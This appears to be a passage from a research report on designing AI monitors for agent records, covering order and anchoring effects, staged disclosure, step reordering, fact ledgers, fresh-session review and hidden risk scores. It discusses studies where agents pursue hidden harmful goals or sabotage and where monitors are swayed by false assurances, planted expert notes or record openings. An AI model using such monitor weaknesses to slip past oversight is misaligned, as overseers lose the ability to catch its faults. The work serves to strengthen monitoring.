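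N × (N/m + 1) / 2

The table assumes 1,000 tokens of instructions per call, 1,000-token summaries, and a record of 500 tool calls averaging 1,000 tokens each.

| Procedure | Calls | Tokens read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reading | 1 | 501,000 |
| One reading with a 50-token reminder after each tool call | 1 | 526,000 |
| Independent chunks of 50,000 tokens | 10 | 510,000 |
| Independent chunks of 5,000 tokens | 100 | 600,000 |
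| Chunks of 5,000 tokens with a carried summary | 101 | 701,000 |
| Incremental review every 50,000 tokens | 10 | 2.76 million |
| Incremental review every 5,000 tokens | 100 | 25.35 million |
| Incremental review after every tool call | 500 | 125.75 million |

With a carried summary, the reviewer also has to write about 100,000 tokens of notes and process the chunks in sequence, whereas independent chunks can run at the same time.

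Short chunks save more computation than the token counts show, because attention compares each token with all the tokens before it. Splitting the record into 5,000-token chunks cuts these comparisons by a factor of about 70, although attention is only part of the computation. Incremental review can take less compute than the table shows if the system stores its computation for the unchanged part of the record and reuses it at the next check.

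Token use grows the same way for agents that reread their own history. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), an agent working through a chain of 120 dependent steps read 2.37 million input tokens in total, although its context in a single call was only about 33,000 tokens. Reading only the end of a record takes far fewer tokens but misses a lot. In the same study, a leading model that saw only the final stretches of twelve real sessions answered 48% of basic monitoring questions correctly. The paper proposes processing the record as it arrives, keeping a structured account of what has happened, and reinterpreting earlier entries in light of later ones. That reinterpretation could have corrected the notes in the lake example if the model had recognized that they needed correcting.

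For a finished record, one full reading plus independent readings of 50,000-token chunks would take about 1.01 million tokens, well under half the number needed for ten incremental reviews. The chunks would give the reviewer a short input in which to find a local fault, and the full reading would keep widely separated steps together. But only the full reading could catch a fault like the missing eligibility check when the relevant steps fell in different chunks, and the record's opening and length can both affect that reading.

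## Whether reordering or repeated reading removes the effect

Forensic examiners try to limit bias by controlling the order in which they see evidence. Developers can copy part of this method by withholding suggestive material, such as an earlier reviewer's opinion, until the AI reviewer has given a verdict. Reordering the agent's own steps is harder because later steps depend on earlier ones. It is also better for detecting an order effect than for removing one. Repeated reading has helped in some experiments where the second reader saw different material from the first, but those experiments did not measure order effects directly.

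### Linear sequential unmasking

A fingerprint examiner who has just studied a suspect's print may start to see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) argues that the examiner should analyse and document the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's. Similarly, someone watching footage of a crime should be asked "Can you identify anyone?" before hearing a particular name.

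Linear sequential unmasking turns this into a general procedure. The examiner starts with the evidence itself and records a judgment. Other relevant information follows in stages, and the examiner records a judgment at each stage before seeing more. Irrelevant information stays out altogether. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, describe an expanded version with three criteria for what should come first:

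- **Biasing power:** the least suggestive material.
- **Objectivity:** the material that depends least on someone's interpretation.
- **Relevance:** the material that bears most directly on the question.

By these criteria, a forensic pathologist should examine the body before reading the dead person's medical history.

Dror would rather change the procedure than warn examiners about bias, because awareness and willpower don't remove bias and trying to suppress it can make it worse. Expert fingerprint examiners have reached conflicting conclusions about the same prints when they were told a different story about the case. Dror says the risk of bias grows with an examiner's discretion, which fits the idea that early impressions matter most when the evidence is ambiguous.

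Otgaar and colleagues cite two experiments with students on how early information affects later judgment. In one, mock jurors gave a tentative verdict and later a final one. Those who first said "innocent" tended to acquit, and those who first said "guilty" were more likely to convict. This is weak evidence that the first verdict influenced the second, because jurors who interpreted the evidence the same way throughout would also give matching verdicts.

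The other experiment varied the order in which students received confirming and disconfirming information from experts and friends before estimating the probability of a military attack. Confirming information from an expert raised the estimate when it came first, and disconfirming information from a friend lowered it when it came first. This is better evidence of primacy, although the reported effects are for particular combinations of source and message. Neither experiment tested whether linear sequential unmasking makes judgments of testimony more accurate.

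The three criteria also leave room for disagreement. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in a fictional abuse case, given a video of the police interview, its transcript and a statement from the suspect. The researchers interpreted the criteria as putting the video first, then the transcript, then the suspect's statement. Sixteen respondents chose that order, while 19 preferred to read the transcript before watching the video. Those who preferred to start with the video called it the original and most accurate evidence. Some of the others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. The same item can be both the most objective and the most suggestive, and the criteria include no rule for which property should decide its place.

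### Staged disclosure for an AI reviewer

A developer could apply the same idea to an agent record roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the reviewer gets | Reason for its place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The task and the agent's permissions | The reviewer can't judge an action without knowing what the agent was allowed to do |
| 2 | Tool calls and their outputs | They are the most direct evidence of what happened |
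| 3 | The agent's explanations | They may contain relevant facts, but also reassuring claims |
| 4 | Notes, labels or scores from earlier reviewers | They are the most suggestive and least direct evidence |

The reviewer would give its first verdict after stage 2 and another after each later stage. As with the video, the right order is debatable, because some tool outputs contain claims as suggestive as the agent's explanations, and the reviewer may need an explanation to understand an unusual command.

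Recording a verdict probably won't make a model stick to it. Committing to a verdict first did little to protect Liu and Gao's reviewer from false assurances. In Bessis and colleagues' criminal cases, giving an earlier rating made the models more sensitive to late evidence.

The first verdict is still useful because the developer can keep it. If the reviewer flags a record at stage 2 but clears it after reading the agent's explanation, a person can check whether the explanation supplied a new fact or only a reassuring claim. Developers also have an advantage over forensic laboratories, because an examiner can't forget a suspect's confession, while a fresh call to a model contains nothing from earlier calls unless the developer includes it.

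Staged disclosure doesn't remove the influence of the record's opening, though, because the tool calls in stage 2 still start with the agent's early work. Weakening that influence would require reordering the steps.

### Which steps can change places

Suppose a customer asks a support agent to change a delivery address, issue a refund and give some information about a shop. The desk's rules require the agent to verify the customer before doing anything else. The agent handles the address change carefully but pays the refund without checking eligibility.

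| Step | Action | Must come after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Verify the customer | Nothing |
| 2 | Change the delivery address | Step 1 |
| 3 | Read the new address back from the database | Step 2 |
| 4 | Look up the order | Step 1 |
| 5 | Pay the refund | Step 4 |
| 6 | Look up the shop's opening hours | Step 1 |
| 7 | Look up the shop's parking | Step 1 |
| 8 | Reply to the customer | All the others |

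Eight steps have 40,320 possible orders, but only 180 respect the dependencies between the steps. For example, the agent can't confirm an address before changing it or refund an order before finding it, but it can deal with the shop questions before or after the address.

Two of the valid orders make a useful comparison:

- 1, **2, 3**, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8
- 1, 6, 7, 4, 5, **2, 3**, 8

The careful address work comes before the refund in one order and after it in the other. The refund is the fifth step in both, so if the swapped steps are equally long, the record's length and the position of the decisive evidence stay the same. The clean twin would use the same two orders, with an eligibility check added to step 4.

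Even this swap could go wrong. If the order lookup in step 4 also returns the customer's address, it will show the new address in the original record. Moving the address change after the lookup would then leave an impossible output in the log, and the reviewer might flag the record for that. Rerunning the tool calls in the new order is safer than cutting and pasting the old log. The agent's comments also need checking, since "now that the address is updated" makes no sense before the update.

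Some steps can't be moved because their order determines whether the record is faulty. If the agent had checked eligibility only after paying, moving the check before the payment would turn a faulty record into a correct one. A change in the verdict would then be right, because the two records would show different conduct.

Real records will often leave much less room to reorder steps than this example does. A coding agent edits a file, runs a test, reads the error and edits the file again, so most of its steps depend on the one before. Reordering works best for records that contain several separate jobs.

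The reviewer could instead start with the final changes to the files or database, then read the unchanged numbered log from the beginning. This puts objective evidence first and keeps each step after the ones it depends on. But knowing about a bad outcome could make a reasonable early action look careless, so the developer would need to compare this reading order with the ordinary one on both faulty and clean records.

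### What an average conceals

Reviewing every record in two valid orders and averaging the results stops the outcome from depending on which order the reviewer got, but it also hides how much the order mattered. Here are three hypothetical reviewers that each read the same 100 faulty records in both orders.

| Reviewer | Flagged in both orders | Flagged only with careful work first | Flagged only with careful work last | Flagged in neither | Average catch rate |
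| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70% |
| B | 55 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 70% |
| C | 55 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 70% |

All three reviewers have the same average, but only Reviewer A is unaffected by order. Reviewer B catches 60% of the faults when the careful work comes first and 80% when it comes last, as the primacy view predicts. If order made no difference, a split as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

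Reviewer C's results are harder to interpret because its catch rate is 70% in both orders, yet its verdict changes on 30 records. It may give inconsistent answers regardless of order, or careful early work may make it more likely to miss the later fault on some records and more likely to catch it on others. Having it read each order several times, as Bounite and Iklassov did with their judges, would help separate these explanations.

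A developer could have a person review every record that gets conflicting verdicts, or flag a record if either reading flags it. The second rule would raise the catch rate to 85% for both B and C, but it would cause more false alarms because every clean record gets two chances to trigger a flag. A fair test would compare this rule with two readings in the same order, since some of the gain would come from the extra reading alone.

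Reordering also can't fix an error that doesn't depend on position. If a reviewer believes a false assurance wherever it appears, it will reach the same wrong verdict in both orders. Agreement between the two verdicts would show that the verdict is stable under that swap, but it could still be wrong.

### Separating the facts from the verdict

A developer can divide the work of reviewing the agent's steps instead of reordering them. The ledger method from *Paranoid Monitors* does this by using separate stages to extract facts and judge them. The paper calls this factored cognition, which means breaking a judgment into smaller tasks that a model can do separately.

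Seven Claude models reviewed bank-transfer records from ShadeArena, a set of tasks in which some agents pursue a hidden harmful goal. The records came in six length ranges, with the fault at one of three positions and 20 records for each combination. In the longest records, the ledger restored a suspicion gap of more than 1.5 points for most types of fault.

Without the ledger, monitors found long harmless records more suspicious than malicious ones, which suggests that a long stretch of innocent work does not always reassure a reviewer. *Paranoid Monitors* calls this paranoia and attributes it to "suspicion heuristics", rough cues that become less reliable as the record grows. Long records may contain more odd but harmless details, and monitors using these cues may react to those details instead of the fault.

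If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, the recovered gap of 1.5 points is three standard deviations (d′ = 3), and a monitor could catch about 83% of faults with 2% false alarms. If the standard deviation is 2 points, d′ falls to 0.75 and the monitor would catch about 10% at the same false-alarm rate. The small samples also make the results for any single combination of length and position imprecise. With a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing 20 malicious records with 20 harmless ones would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 points either side of the measured gap.

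Moving the fault between three positions tests whether its depth matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the opening, which stays in place. With the ledger, the judging stage works from a shorter text, the extraction stage doesn't have to reach a verdict, and the two tasks no longer share a prompt. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, even if an early impression wasn't the problem.

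With a ledger, the extracting model still has to read the whole record, so it can miss a fact for the same reasons as an ordinary reviewer, and the judge can't recover what it misses. A neutral list of facts can also hide why something matters. "Opened the payroll file" is alarming if the task was to fix a printer, but not if it was to prepare wages. The refund example is harder still, because the decisive fact is something the agent didn't do, and an extractor that lists only events would leave it out.

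*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* describes a related method in which one monitor picks out relevant excerpts and another scores them. It reports that monitors often did better with less information about the agent's reasoning and actions, across three environments where agents attempted sabotage. Selecting excerpts handles relevance better than listing every fact, but the first monitor then makes part of the judgment. If the opening of the record biases that monitor toward suspicion, it might pass on odd-looking lines without the context that makes them harmless.

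The best design seems to depend on the model. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared five review strategies on five models. Blind debate, in which the judge sees the arguments of two debaters but not the record itself, had the best average performance. For GPT-4o, it raised the AUC, the probability that a faulty record gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, by 0.31. Direct review was enough for GPT-5, and no strategy helped the weak GPT-4o-mini much. Developers have since replaced all three models, and the stronger ones available now may gain less from elaborate procedures. The debaters also read the record, so its opening could still affect what they argue.

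### Reading again in a fresh session

Repeated reading can make up for a reviewer's random misses, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias. Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of faults on each reading, and a record is flagged if any of three readings flags it. If the misses are random, the chance of missing a given fault all three times is 6.4%, so the three readings catch about 94% of faults. If the reviewer misses the same 40% every time, the catch rate stays at 60%. An order effect could likewise recur on every reading if the record is always read in the same order.

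Brown and colleagues' false expert note overturned verdicts even though each was the majority of three readings. Repeated reading didn't prevent this because the note was in the prompt each time.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether changing what the second reader sees helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, divided equally between code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each, 150 in all, and had the same model review the work under four conditions. The table gives precision (the share of reported problems that matched a planted error), recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer found) and F1, which combines the two.

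| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| First review in the same session | The whole conversation that produced the work | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

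The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after correcting for multiple comparisons). It did not clearly beat a single review in the original session (p = 0.26), so the experiment doesn't establish that a fresh reader is better than one who has seen everything. The experiment better supports using a fresh session when a developer has already decided to run a second review.

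Song's first version of the paper reported an advantage over all three alternatives, but the advantage came mostly from the first of three runs. The fresh session's F1 was 37.2% in that run, then 25.0% and 23.7%. In the third run, it was level with the second same-session review. Song also dropped one run of the single-review condition because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so they might not have been the model's raw output. With that run included, all three advantages would have been statistically significant.

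Even the clearer result has several possible explanations. Starting a fresh session removes the earlier verdict, but it also removes the long conversation and any sign that the model wrote the work itself. Song cites research by Tsui in which models often failed to correct mistakes in their own output that they could correct when the same text came from outside. The instructions for the two reviews also differed in language. The fresh reader who also saw the original request scored lower than the one who saw only the work, as anchoring would predict, but the difference was not statistically clear (p = 0.057).

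All 30 pieces contained planted errors, so the study can't show whether a fresh reviewer would wrongly reject error-free work, although the fresh reviewer's higher precision is encouraging.

A monitor can use only part of this method. Song's fresh reviewer could ignore the conversation because it was checking a finished product. A monitor checking an agent's conduct needs the history, because any harmful act would be recorded there. It can leave out an earlier reviewer's conversation and notes, but it still has to read the opening of the agent record.

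### Hiding an earlier score

A similar experiment on financial monitoring shows why leaving out the earlier verdict may not be enough. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) audited an AI system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. A statistical model gives each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1. One agent collects evidence, another finds relevant regulations, and an AI judge decides whether to flag the case. A separate rule can also flag it based on scores for the linked wallets.

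The researchers first gave the judge identical evidence with a risk score of either 0.10 or 0.90. On real transactions, Llama 3.1 8B flagged every case with the high score and none with the low one. This was partly because the prompt told the judge to match its verdict to the risk level, and partly because the transaction data were anonymous numbers that gave it little other basis for a verdict. But when the researchers wrote cases with clear facts that contradicted the score, Llama 3.1 8B still followed the score in 96% of calls, compared with 16% for Llama 3.1 70B.

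In a "blind-first" version of the system, the judge never sees a score. The wallet rule runs separately, and a person reviews any case where the rule and the judge disagree, or where the regulations the judge cites don't support its flag. The table compares the two versions on 80 legitimate transactions, split by their earlier risk score, and eight illicit ones.

| Judge | Score in prompt | Flags on legitimate, high-score cases | Flags on legitimate, low-score cases | Flags on illicit cases | Legitimate cases sent to a person |
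| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Visible | 86% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Visible | 57% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hidden | 72% | 37% | 75% | 73% |

Hiding the score removed its direct influence, since changing the hidden value left all 600 of the judge's replies identical. But removing an anchor helps only if the judge can reach a sound verdict from the remaining information. With the score hidden, Llama flagged every transaction, so its verdicts did not separate illicit transactions from legitimate ones. Qwen did somewhat better, but its 75% catch rate is very uncertain because it is based on only eight illicit transactions.

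A blind judge could do much better when the facts were readable. When the researchers hid the score and supplied a neutral prompt and the relevant regulations, Qwen2.5 14B flagged 99% of the written cases that broke a rule and almost none of those that complied. They wrote these cases to be unambiguous, so the result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast for real records.

The hidden score also reached the judge indirectly, because the investigating agent had seen it and this affected how the agent searched. A simple classifier could separate high-score from low-score legitimate cases with an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance, using features such as the number of wallet lookups, tool errors and whether the agent had run out of steps. The score also affected the searches for regulations, which found 14% of the case-specific clauses on the written cases, compared with 52% for searches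 based on the facts. These effects probably partly explain why Qwen flagged legitimate cases with high scores more often than those with low ones, even though it couldn't see the scores.

Dror describes the same problem in the justice system, where police, forensic examiners and courts are not independent checks because each can bias what the next one receives. This can also happen with agent records when a cheap screening model selects passages for a stronger reviewer. Deleting the screener's score doesn't make the stronger reviewer blind if the selection reveals what the screener flagged. That reviewer would need the original record, or passages that someone chose without seeing the score.

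Blind review can also increase the share of legitimate cases sent to a person. With Qwen as the judge, that share rose from 57% to 73%, and with Llama it doubled to 100%. Chaughule and colleagues present this as a trade-off, since all eight illicit cases also reached a person under blind review, compared with fewer than half before. The people reviewing these cases can be anchored too, so they would have the same reason as a fingerprint examiner to record their own judgment before looking at the scores.
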